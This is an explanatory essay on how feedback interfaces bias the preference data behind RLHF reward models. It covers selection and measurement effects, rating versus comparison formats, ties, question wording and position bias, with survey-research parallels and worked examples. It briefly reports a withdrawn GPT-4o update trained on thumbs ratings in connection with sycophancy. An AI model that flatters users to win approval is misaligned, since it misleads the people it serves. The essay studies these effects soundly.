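# How Feedback Interfaces Bias Preference Data, and How to Correct for It

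## How a click becomes a training signal

Preference data are records of which AI responses people chose, rated or reacted to. Companies that build chatbots use these data to rank models and train new ones. Some of the records come from paid annotators, who compare responses for hours on a screen built for the purpose. Others come from ordinary users, who click a thumbs-up or regenerate button while doing something else. In both cases, the interface limits what people can express, and its design affects who responds and what they say. A model trained on preference data therefore learns from the effects of the interface as well as from people's preferences.

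### One prompt and four controls

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft an email to her landlord about a broken boiler. The draft appears with thumbs-up, thumbs-down and regenerate buttons underneath. On another day, the same chatbot might show her two drafts side by side and ask which is better, or open a pop-up asking her to rate the conversation out of five. Not every product offers all of these options. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no feedback mechanism. The rest almost always asked for negative feedback, and asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail.

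If the tenant picks one of two drafts, the developer gets a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Most training on human preferences uses this format, which is coarser than necessary. Nathan Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, that annotators in Anthropic's early work marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but training reduced each mark to a win or a loss.

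A thumbs-down yields a prompt, one response and a one-bit rating, with no second response for comparison. Some algorithms can train on these unpaired ratings directly. A developer can also turn thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a separate score for training, as OpenAI did in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days. OpenAI's policy, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, allows the company to train on the whole conversation around a rated response, even if the user has opted out of having her chats used that way. The only conversations of hers in the training data may therefore be the ones she chose to rate.

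Regenerating leaves the developer with two responses to one prompt and no stated preference between them. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents that in May 2023, ChatGPT followed the click by asking whether the new response was better, worse or the same. If the tenant ignores the question, somebody has to guess why she clicked. Her four out of five in the pop-up covers the whole conversation, so it doesn't identify which message made her withhold the fifth point. Ratings can become training pairs when several responses to the same prompt have them (Lambert describes matching the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one), but a single rating can't form a pair.

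Votes, stars and thumbs are explicit feedback, meaning judgments that people give on purpose. Implicit feedback is an action, such as regenerating, copying, editing or leaving, that someone takes for another reason and a developer interprets as a judgment. If the tenant rewrites the second paragraph of the email to get her boiler fixed, a developer can treat her version as the preferred response and the chatbot's as the rejected one. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses this method.

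Researchers disagree about whether some feedback is explicit or implicit. Suppose she types "no, make it firmer". *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts corrections as explicit feedback, while *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) treats feedback of this kind, taken from chat logs, as implicit. It seems better to classify the message by its purpose, which suggests it is implicit, because she typed it to get a firmer email and someone else later interpreted it as a judgment. Such interpretations don't always improve training. When Liu and colleagues trained models using the content of these messages as well as whether they were positive or negative, the models did better on a benchmark of short questions but no better on one with longer, more complex questions.

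### From records to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people are predicted to prefer. Lambert (2026) divides it into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, the developer starts with a chatbot, a language model that can follow instructions. Second, the developer collects preference data and uses them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Third, the chatbot writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is used in place of the tenant and everyone like her because no one could ask them about every response the chatbot produces in training.

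To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

or, put differently, the log-odds that A beats B equal r(A) − r(B). Say the formal draft scores 2 and the chatty one scores 1. The difference is 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose the formal draft. Training runs this backwards: if 73 people in 100 chose the formal draft, the fitting procedure moves the scores until they differ by about 1. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both drafts would change nothing.

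If the same drafts appear on a small screen that cuts off the formal one halfway down, and only 60 people in 100 choose it, the fitted difference drops to about 0.4. The emails haven't changed, but the formula has no term for the screen, so the fit attributes the whole drop to the emails. A reward model trained on enough comparisons like this would rate formal emails as worse than people think they are. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert makes the general point that the single number combines helpfulness, tone and length with the annotator's psychology, the interface, and any influence from how the comparison was framed.

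OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training a model on reward signals from many sources, with the choice of signals and their weights shaping how the model behaves. The company then shows a promising candidate to a small share of users and compares it with the current model on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Clicks are therefore used twice, in training and again in the decision to launch. If the interface favours a certain kind of response, the same bias can push the new model towards that kind of response and then inflate its results in the test.

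It is hard to say how much of any current chatbot's behavior comes from clicks. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitating good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. It mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to measure, where no answer key exists to expose a biased label. Lambert adds that the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that some applications use their users' choices only to evaluate models. But Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI trained reward models for GPT-4 on responses that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, together with further labelled comparisons.

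### Affordances

In interface design, an affordance is an action that an interface makes possible or easy, such as clicking a regenerate button or a thumbs-up icon. The perceptual psychologist James Gibson coined the term in the 1970s for a relation between the world and an animal or person. A flat rock, for example, affords sitting to a creature of the right size. Donald Norman's *Affordances and Design* explains that an affordance in Gibson's sense need not be visible or known to anyone. Norman applied the term to the design of everyday objects, but *Affordances* (McGrenere and Ho, 2000) points out that he changed its meaning. He was concerned with perceived affordances, the actions that a user can see are available.

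This distinction matters for feedback data. A thumbs-down button that appears only when the user hovers over a response, or presses and holds it on a phone, exists in Gibson's sense, but it is effectively absent for a user who never does either. Frik and colleagues found controls of this kind, and others inside menus where people would expect settings. When a log records "no thumbs-down" for such a user, that is very weak evidence about the response.

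Affordances also come in degrees. Cooper and Zafiroglu use a scheme from Jenny Davis in which a technology may request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, depending on who is using it. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in 2023 and used the answers to analyse its feedback features. They interpreted the features as encouraging short, frequent judgments of performance and discouraging discussion among users. The interface has since changed, but the scheme is still useful for auditing a new one, because checking only whether it has a feedback button is too crude.

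### Whether people answer, and what they say

A label reaches a dataset only if someone gives feedback and that feedback says something in particular. The chance of a recorded thumbs-down is therefore a product:

P(recorded thumbs-down) = P(feedback given) × P(thumbs-down, if feedback given)

The interface can alter either factor, and both also depend on the prompt, the response and the user. A response's feedback propensity is the probability that it receives recorded feedback when shown to a given user. A selection effect distorts which judgments get recorded, because some people, prompts or responses draw more feedback than others. A measurement effect changes the judgment itself through how the question or the responses are presented.

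In a hypothetical example, a thousand tenants see the same draft; 800 like it and 200 don't. Annoyed people are more likely to click, so 5% of the unhappy tenants use the thumbs buttons, compared with 1% of the happy ones. The log shows 10 thumbs-down and 8 thumbs-up, an approval rate of 44% for a draft that 80% of its readers liked. If 2% of each group had clicked instead, the log would show 16 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, matching the true 80% approval rate. Overall participation is about 2% in both cases, so the error comes from the difference in click rates between the two groups.

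Suppose next that a pop-up asks "Did this help?" and all thousand tenants answer, which removes selection bias. But 50 of the tenants who disliked the draft say yes because it saved them some typing, and approval comes out at 85%. Collecting more answers to the same question would not correct this error, but changing the wording might.

A distortion in the feedback biases a ranking when it varies with the response, as when blunt answers draw more angry clicks than evasive ones of the same quality. A distortion that affects every response equally does little damage to the ranking.

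Both effects can easily arise in real products. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback in the user's own messages. In the rest, the lack of feedback may mean that the user was satisfied, was indifferent or had simply left. Frik and colleagues found products that invited both praise and complaint on the web but only complaint on mobile, so pooling data from the two platforms would make phone users look harder to please. They also tested a prototype on only 13 eBay users, who disagreed about whether the thumbs icons referred to the text just generated or to the feature as a whole, so two people could click the same icon to rate different things.

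A single design choice can produce both effects. If a thumbs-down opens a long form, some users will learn to stop clicking (selection), and others may learn to click thumbs-up to avoid the form (measurement). Survey researchers call the second habit motivated misreporting, in which respondents learn which answers trigger follow-up questions and avoid giving them.

### The parallel in survey research

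Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades under the name of total survey error. Robert Groves and colleagues' version of the framework divides survey errors into errors of representation and errors of measurement. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) describes both in terms of a data table, where measurement errors are wrong values in the cells and representation errors are a mix of cases that differs from the target population. Selection effects correspond to representation errors, and measurement effects correspond to measurement errors.

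Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, apply the idea to AI training data. They argue that labelling responses is much like filling in a web survey, and that opinion questions, such as "which response is better?", are especially sensitive to context. In their account, selection bias arises when people's propensity to take part is correlated with their propensity to give a particular label. Their example is a health insurance survey whose invitations go out in doctors' waiting rooms. People there are more likely both to receive the invitation and to be insured, so the survey overstates coverage. The invented thumbs data above had the same kind of bias, because being unhappy made users more likely to click.

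Total survey error doesn't fit chatbot logs perfectly, because a survey begins with a list of people to ask and a fixed set of questions, whereas a chatbot log begins with whatever people happened to do. In *TED-On*, Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) adapted the framework to such digital traces and added platform affordances error, for behaviour that results from a platform's norms and design. They class it as a measurement error, but note that when a design inhibits people so thoroughly that they leave no trace, those people in effect become non-respondents, and the problem is one of representation.

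The best direct evidence that screen layout can change labels and the models trained on them comes from *Annotation Sensitivity*, by Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023). In their experiment, 917 paid annotators judged whether tweets from a set of 3,000 contained hate speech or offensive language. Each annotator was randomly assigned to one of five layouts, so differences between the groups are an unlikely explanation for the results. One layout put both questions on a single screen, and the others separated them, in different orders. Annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech on the single screen and 33.5% when they judged their whole batch for hate speech first. The researchers then trained classifiers on each set of labels using BERT, a small language model by today's standards. Against pooled test labels, the single-screen version did worst at detecting offensive language, with a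 balanced accuracy of 0.772, compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the others, but it did not do worst at detecting hate speech.

That loss is modest, and the task is quite different from choosing between two chatbot responses, but the result does establish the mechanism. Later work has mostly developed the theory. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models each label as a noisy reading of a hidden true value, and leaves open whether that value is the same for everyone or differs from person to person. For preferences, it seems more likely to differ, since two tenants can want different emails. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) warns against the common practice of treating agreement between annotators as proof that the labels are good. Annotators may agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. An interface that nudges everyone towards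 the same response would also raise agreement, and a team that tracked only agreement would mistake the bias for an improvement.

### What to log

There is little direct evidence about chatbots themselves. Lambert calls the design of preference interfaces "more of an art than a science" and says the effects of subtle interface changes are not well studied. Part of the reason must be that researchers lack access to the data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. If nobody described the interface, outsiders can't study its effects, and neither can the developer's own staff after a few redesigns.

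Survey organisations deal with this by keeping paradata, which are records of the survey process such as the time spent on each screen and the device used. Members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research's Transparency Initiative also agree to disclose question wording, the order of response options and how they recruited respondents. The equivalent list for a feedback interface is short, but most of it is impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

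| Log | What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Where each response stood, in what order it appeared, and whether chance decided | Estimating position bias, a tendency to choose a response because of where or when it appears |
| Timing | When each response began and finished, when the controls appeared, when the person clicked | Telling a hurried click from a considered one, and a slow response from a bad one |
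| Length shown | The full length of each response and the part visible without scrolling or expanding | Checking whether people judged text that they could have seen |
| Controls offered | Every control available, including those behind a menu or a hover, with device and app version | Telling people who declined to answer from people who had no means to |
| Wording | The exact question, labels and options, in the language shown | Comparing answers across redesigns |
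| Non-responses | Every response and pop-up that drew no feedback, and the rule that decided who saw the request | Estimating feedback propensity, which needs the silent cases as a denominator |

Teams will be most tempted to skip recording non-responses, because they make up nearly all the volume and seem to contain no information. Without them, researchers can do some analysis of the feedback people gave but can learn almost nothing about who didn't respond.

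Logging at this level of detail reduces privacy, as Eckman and colleagues acknowledge, and policies that protect privacy can limit later analysis. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers its commercial products, that it separates feedback from user and customer identifiers before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. This sensible protection also prevents an analyst from comparing the conversations a person rated with those they didn't. Under such a policy, any estimate of feedback propensity has to rely on logged information about the prompt, the response and the screen.

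## Choosing the question: ratings, comparisons and wording

The designer of a feedback interface decides how many responses a person judges at once, which answers the person can give and how the question is worded. Each decision can affect the measurement, because the same person's answers may imply different preferences when the format changes.

### What each format keeps

Suppose the interface asks the tenant to rate one draft of her boiler email on a seven-point scale, and she gives it a 5. Her rating shows roughly how good she found the draft. But a neighbour who liked it equally might give it a 6, and the rating doesn't show whether she would have preferred another draft. If the interface asks her to choose between two drafts instead, her personal scale no longer matters, but her choice doesn't show whether both were excellent or both were useless. The Bradley-Terry model can't recover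 this, since it uses only the difference between the two drafts' scores.

| Format | What it records | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of one response | Quality on the rater's own scale | Differences too small to move the rating |
| Forced choice between two | The winner | The margin, indifference, and whether either response was any good |
| Choice with a "tie" button | The winner, or the lack of one | Whether the two were equally good, equally bad or hard to judge |
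| Choice with "tie" and "both are bad" | The same, plus pairs that fell below the person's standard | The margin, and the quality of most winners |
| Graded comparison ("slightly better", "much better") | The winner and a rough margin | Whether either response was any good |
| Ranking of several | The order of every pair in the list | The size of the gaps |
| A slider for each of several | Order, gaps and rough quality | How the person would rate each response alone |

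Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons from one task, but the comparisons aren't independent. An annotator who misreads one response can get three of the six wrong.

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six feedback formats. Each of 360 people used one format to steer a program that either summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photos. People who rated one option at a time went through more rounds before they stopped. In the summarising task, people took longer over a list than over a pair, but no longer per option. The researchers recommend a list in which people place options at labelled levels, with ties allowed. But different formats ran on different optimisation algorithms, so the format may not explain all of the results. The findings also may not carry over to chatbot responses,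 because four long responses take much more reading than four photos. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts rated a tool for comparing many options as more efficient than pairs, but they all tried the pairs first, and the sample was too small for a significance claim.

### When ratings and choices disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and choices imply the same preferences about chatbot responses. Annotators rated responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators chose between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then turned the ratings into choices, so that a 5 beat a 4. The ratings and choices matched on only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

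Most of the mismatches were fairly mild. In 45% of all pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. In another 14.2%, the ratings favoured one response and the choice favoured the other.

It is also unclear how much of this disagreement the format caused, because people disagree even when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. Applying the same rule to their comparison of ratings with choices gives about 63%. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the first uses a majority of three, but they suggest that changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator.

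Random disagreement mostly averages out in a large dataset, but a systematic shift doesn't, and the second half of the study offers some evidence of one. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. People then judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by choosing, the reward model trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A team that tested only with side-by-side choices would therefore have concluded that choices make much better training data, even though testing with ratings showed almost no difference.

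Economics has firmer evidence of systematic shifts. Since the 1970s, researchers have found that many people choose a likely small prize over a long shot at a bigger one, yet put a higher price on the long shot. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that in 80% of comparisons, the safer option did better when people chose than when they stated values. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reproduced such reversals with lotteries and delayed payments, in samples of about 150 people each. The reversals disappeared when participants valued lotteries by naming an equivalent probability instead of a sum of money, or delayed payments by naming an equivalent wait. This suggests part of the problem is translating an option into an unfamiliar unit. Rating an email in stars seems at least as hard as pricing a lottery in dollars.

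Ratings and choices sometimes agree. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), responses written with attention to a user's implied meaning were rated higher, and new participants then preferred them in 67.6% of 290 side-by-side choices. The researchers chose those pairs after seeing the ratings, so the result doesn't show how often the two formats agree in general.

### One response at a time, or two together

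In an experiment published in 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, about $24 against $20. People who saw both offered more for the bigger one, about $27 against $19.

Hsee argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number hardly affects their judgment when they see only one dictionary. A torn cover, however, looks bad without any comparison. When people see both dictionaries, they can tell that 20,000 entries is better than 10,000, so the number affects their judgment more. Psychologists call judging one option alone separate evaluation and judging options side by side joint evaluation.

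Everyone in Hsee's experiment answered in dollars, so the reversal came from the number of dictionaries people saw, not from the response scale. A designer therefore has to decide both whether people rate or choose and whether they see one response or several. Bansal and colleagues changed both at once, so their study can't separate the two effects. Putting a slider under each of four responses doesn't make people evaluate them separately because, as Ou and colleagues point out, any list encourages people to compare its items.

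Side-by-side judgments can be useful even though chatbot users mostly see one response at a time. In the dictionary example, joint evaluation gave the more sensible answer. If one draft tells the landlord by what date he must repair the boiler and the other doesn't, the tenant may notice the omission only when she sees both. The same comparison could also make her care that one draft is slightly warmer in tone, which she would never have noticed otherwise. Joint evaluation gives more weight to features that are hard to judge alone, so the designer has to ask whether those features would matter to someone using the response.

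The danger is clearest in experiments with AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took responses that a judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases, while verdicts based on separate scores flipped in about 9%. The researchers also built pairs of equally good responses. Separate scores tied on at least 84% of these pairs, and pairwise verdicts on at most 7%. The judges were open-weight models from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to newer models or to people. Style changes may also affect separate scores less partly because the scores are coarse, in which case they would miss small improvements too.

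### Ties and missing opinions

A tie button changes the data even when few people have strong views. Suppose that of 100 tenants comparing the formal and chatty drafts, 20 prefer the formal one, 10 prefer the chatty one and 70 see no real difference. The developer can handle these 70 in several ways.

- If the developer drops the ties, as Bansal and colleagues did when training their reward model, the formal draft wins 67% of the remaining votes and the fitted score gap is about 0.7.
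- If each tie counts as half a win for each draft, the formal draft wins 55% and the gap is about 0.2.
- If the interface has no tie button, all 70 must pick something. Say 50 of them pick the chatty draft because it is longer and looks more thorough, and 20 pick the formal one. The chatty draft now wins 60 to 40.

Habits and superficial features influence a forced choice most when people have little preference between the two responses. A tie button reduces that influence, but dropping the ties afterwards makes a weak preference look strong. Counting each tie as half a win for each response avoids this, because the training loss on a tied pair is then smallest when the two scores are equal.

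People differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six annotators judged 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the disagreements among the other five, one annotator called a tie and another picked a winner. When two annotators both picked a winner, they agreed well. A written rule for when to call a tie might therefore reduce disagreement more than recruiting extra annotators.

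"Tie" and "I don't know" should also have separate buttons. In Ou and colleagues' summarising task, people who had to rank without ties ticked "I don't know" more often than people who could rank two summaries equally, so some probably used it in place of a tie. The researchers also compared moving a slider to its midpoint with ticking "I don't know". They found no significant difference and took this to support earlier work that treats the two alike. But their Bayes factor of 0.64 is little evidence for or against a difference, so logging the two answers separately is safer.

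Survey researchers use the term non-attitudes for answers that people with no opinion give only because the form requires one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for them in PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,400 people scored chatbot responses out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes. They had selected the cases for inconsistency, so these figures don't show how common non-attitudes are. The greeting's scores may reflect joint evaluation rather than a missing opinion, because PRISM showed people up to four responses to their opening message, and the same greeting may have looked poor beside one set and good beside another.

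Letting people decline to give a rating keeps some meaningless numbers out of the data. After each conversation in PRISM, participants rated the response they had chosen on seven attributes and could answer "not applicable" for any of them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that in conversations with no set topic, participants chose "not applicable" 21% of the time for whether the response reflected their values and 19% of the time for diversity. But a 2002 study by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick and colleagues suggested that "no opinion" options also attract people who could have given a meaningful answer with a little more effort. It makes sense to offer the option for questions about values, and to check whether people choose it faster than they could have read the response.

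### Labels on the scale

The numbers on a scale can change what people think it means. In a 1991 study, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how successful they had been in life. On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% placed themselves in the bottom half, compared with only 13% on a scale from −5 to 5. People apparently took 0 to mean a lack of success and −5 to mean failure. A five-star rating has the same ambiguity, since one star could mean "slightly useful" or "harmful".

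Written definitions help, but they also build in a judgment about which differences matter. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes an open dataset of human comparisons, instructs annotators to mark a response "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. The same label applies to major differences in readability and formatting. A reward model trained on these preference strengths could therefore penalize a badly laid out answer as heavily as a wrong one.

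Recording how strongly people prefer a response is useful if strong preferences are more stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point comparison and invited ten participants back three days later to repeat 75 judgments. They favoured the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". With so few repeats, the gap could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless kept only the clear preferences, which left 291 of 821 usable judgments. Giving slight preferences less weight would have been less drastic than discarding them, which leaves a reward model with little data on close cases.

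### Wording and neighbouring questions

Small changes in wording can alter answers to opinion questions. In reviewing this literature, Kern and colleagues note that survey respondents answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising than when asked whether it should "allow" it. The question "Which response is more helpful?" is also ambiguous because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each annotator could give the same answer every time, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem.

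Asking people for their general priorities doesn't get around this. Chen and colleagues compared what PRISM participants had said they valued with how they scored 29,347 responses. Features that the survey never mentioned, including length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as closely related to the scores as text measures of the qualities it did mention. More specific comments were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores. A designer who wants to know about length should therefore ask about it directly.

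The order of questions also affects the answers. In an experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it followed a question about offensive language. Kern and colleagues, whose later experiment showed that the share of tweets marked as hate speech depended on the screen layout, found a similar drop for offensive language. Annotators who answered one question for their whole batch before starting the other marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second round. However, models did no better when tested on labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from a different one, so they probably hadn't just learned patterns specific to their own layout. A form that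 asks about accuracy, tone and safety should randomise the order of the questions or put the most important one first.

A question must also make clear what it covers. The French government site compar:IA, where the public compares anonymous chatbots, lets people vote on a whole conversation and react to individual messages. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe these as distinct signals, but the site's leaderboard uses both. Someone can like three messages and still vote against the conversation because the fourth was wrong, so anyone who combines votes and reactions in one ranking needs to check that they agree.

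### Asking people to judge the way the model assumes

Every training method assumes a preference model, a formula for how people's choices follow from what they value. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to use the interface to bring people's choices closer to that formula. Most designers try to keep the interface from influencing people.

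Their participants watched a vehicle move around a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching a goal. After learning these rules, participants compared pairs of short paths. One preference model uses partial return, the points collected along each path. Another uses regret, the points a path gives up compared with the best possible decisions. In both models, the difference between two paths on that measure determines the probability of choosing one, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

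Suppose the goal is six moves away. Path A makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a return of −1. Path B makes three moves towards the goal and picks up no coins, for a return of −3, so A is better by partial return. But after B the vehicle can reach the goal in three more moves and finish with 44 points, while after A it needs nine and finishes with 40. B is therefore better by regret, since A has a regret of 4 and B has none.

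The researchers measured how well each model predicted people's choices. They then trained a reward function on those choices and checked how often it led to near-optimal driving.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Fit to the intended model | Driving learned from the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's return or regret | 39–43 | Better for both | Better for both |
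| Trained people to calculate return or regret | 10 | Better for both | Worse for return, better for regret |
| Trained people in one game, tested them in another | 10 | Better for return, no change for regret | Better for both |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Better for return, no significant change for regret | Better for both |
| Changed only the question, in a game with an element of chance | 10 | No significant change for either target | Better for one target, mixed for regret |

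Displaying the numbers worked well but is impossible in practice, because it requires already knowing what people value. Changing the question is much easier. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect on the fit to regret.

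In the game with chance, entering a tunnel sent the vehicle to a random exit, so a good decision could end badly. The researchers asked some people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping they would consider how each path changed the vehicle's prospects. The wording had no significant effect of that kind, but it had an unintended one, moving choices significantly towards regret.

The regret training did not transfer to a new game. People learned to calculate regret in the delivery game and then judged paths in a spaceship game, but their choices fit the regret model no better than those of untrained people. The researchers suspect that the calculation tired people, and participants' reports of their focus support this. Untrained people's choices were also already close to the regret model, which left little room for improvement.

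With nine or ten people per group, the null results are weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. The significant results are also weaker than they look, because the tests compared individual judgments, and judgments from the same person tend to be alike. The findings also don't apply directly to ordinary chatbot comparisons. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain, most chatbot training treats a response as a single step, which largely removes the difference between these preference models. The difference should matter more when people judge AI agents partway through a long task, because the agent with the most impressive progress so far can be different from the one making the best decisions.

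### Fitting people to the algorithm

An obvious objection is that if a formula describes people badly, the developer should fix the formula, not teach people to imitate it. The researchers reply that they leave people's values alone and change only how people turn those values into answers. They add that a simpler formula may need less data, and that even the best formula will fit real people imperfectly.

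Every alternative also influences raters. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, observe that developers already tell raters how to interpret "good" behaviour before rating begins. Asking "Which do you prefer?" influences raters too, because each must decide what the question means.

Still, the risk raised in the objection is real, and the study contains an example. Training people to follow partial return made their choices fit that model much better, yet the reward function learned from those choices performed worse than the one learned from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering rewards from partial returns. They could tell that the reward function was worse because they had written the game's rules and knew the right answer. Chatbot developers have no known right answer to check against, so a team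 that optimised its interface for fit could make its data less accurate without noticing.

Whether the influence is legitimate depends on what the answers are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising authority over how a model behaves. Teaching annotators to apply a company's rule about medical advice fits the first role well. But if the company claims that its model reflects what the public wants, the same teaching undermines that claim, because the annotators' answers partly repeat the company's instructions.

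### Matching the format to the use

The best default is to ask for the kind of judgment the finished product will depend on, and to add a second format for whatever the first can't record. If the product offers the tenant two drafts to choose from, side-by-side choices with a tie button match how she will use it. If it sends her a single draft, comparisons are still good at detecting small differences, but the developer should also collect ratings on a random sample of the same responses, each shown alone. When a feature wins side by side but makes no difference alone, the developer has to decide whether it is like the missing repair date, which the tenant would want if she knew about it, or like the slightly warmer tone.

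A system that decides whether a draft is good enough to send, or whether to refuse a request, can't rely on Bradley-Terry scores alone, because the best of several bad responses can still win every comparison. It also needs ratings with written definitions, or at least a "both are bad" button whose votes the developer keeps separate from ties. For an agent working through a long task, the question should specify whether people are judging the result so far or the decisions that led to it.

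The final evaluation should include a feedback format other than the one used for the training data, because the verdict on Bansal and colleagues' reward models depended heavily on the format of the test.

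## Placing two answers on the screen

When an interface presents two answers, one has to come first. This may be the answer on the left of a wide screen, the one on top on a phone, or the one a voice assistant reads first. How much the order matters varies greatly with the layout. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found an almost even split between left and right on the French comparison site compar:IA when both answers arrived in the same way. At the other extreme, order had a large effect in the coding tool Copilot Arena.

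### A tool in which the top answer nearly always won

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. When a programmer paused, the extension suggested two pieces of code from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepted the top one, pressing Shift+Tab accepted the bottom one, and continuing to type rejected both. Accepting a suggestion put it in the programmer's file and counted as a vote for the model that wrote it. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

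Users chose the top completion 86% of the time. Differences in model quality or speed can't explain this preference, because the software randomly assigned which model went on top and showed neither completion until both were ready.

Chi and colleagues concluded from decision times that people weren't choosing the top completion automatically. Reflex was an obvious explanation, because choosing the top completion takes one key instead of two, and that key, Tab, also accepts suggestions in ordinary completion tools. But users who chose the top completion took a median of 6 seconds, and those who chose the bottom one took 9.

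Six seconds is too long for most users to have hit Tab the moment the suggestions appeared, but it doesn't show that they read both. A completion could run to 20 lines by default, and 6 seconds is enough to read the top one, check it against the surrounding code and accept it without reading the other. The researchers also found that users who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were similar, as one would expect of people comparing them, but users who chose the top one showed no such trend. Many votes for the top completion may therefore have come from users who evaluated it carefully but didn't read the other.

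The top completion also came first in reading order, and its key was more familiar and easier to press. These advantages always went together, so we can't separate their effects using the votes. Laboratory work suggests that effort alone can matter. Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen (2017), in *Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act*, asked people to report which way dots were moving by moving their left or right hand, and made one hand harder to move. Reports shifted towards the easier hand, and some of the shift persisted when people later answered by voice. *Motor Cost Influences Perceptual Decisions* found a similar bias from subtle differences in effort, even though the bias made participants less accurate. Judging dots is very different from judging code, and neither experiment measures how much of the 86% is due to the Shift key.

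### What random order leaves behind

Suppose that a share s of votes goes to the top completion whatever it contains, and that the rest go to whichever completion the user prefers. Because the order is random, the preferred completion is on top half the time, so the top one wins

s + (1 − s)/2

of all votes. Setting this equal to 0.86 gives s = 0.72. In this simple model, position decides 72% of the votes, and only 28% carry any information about the code.

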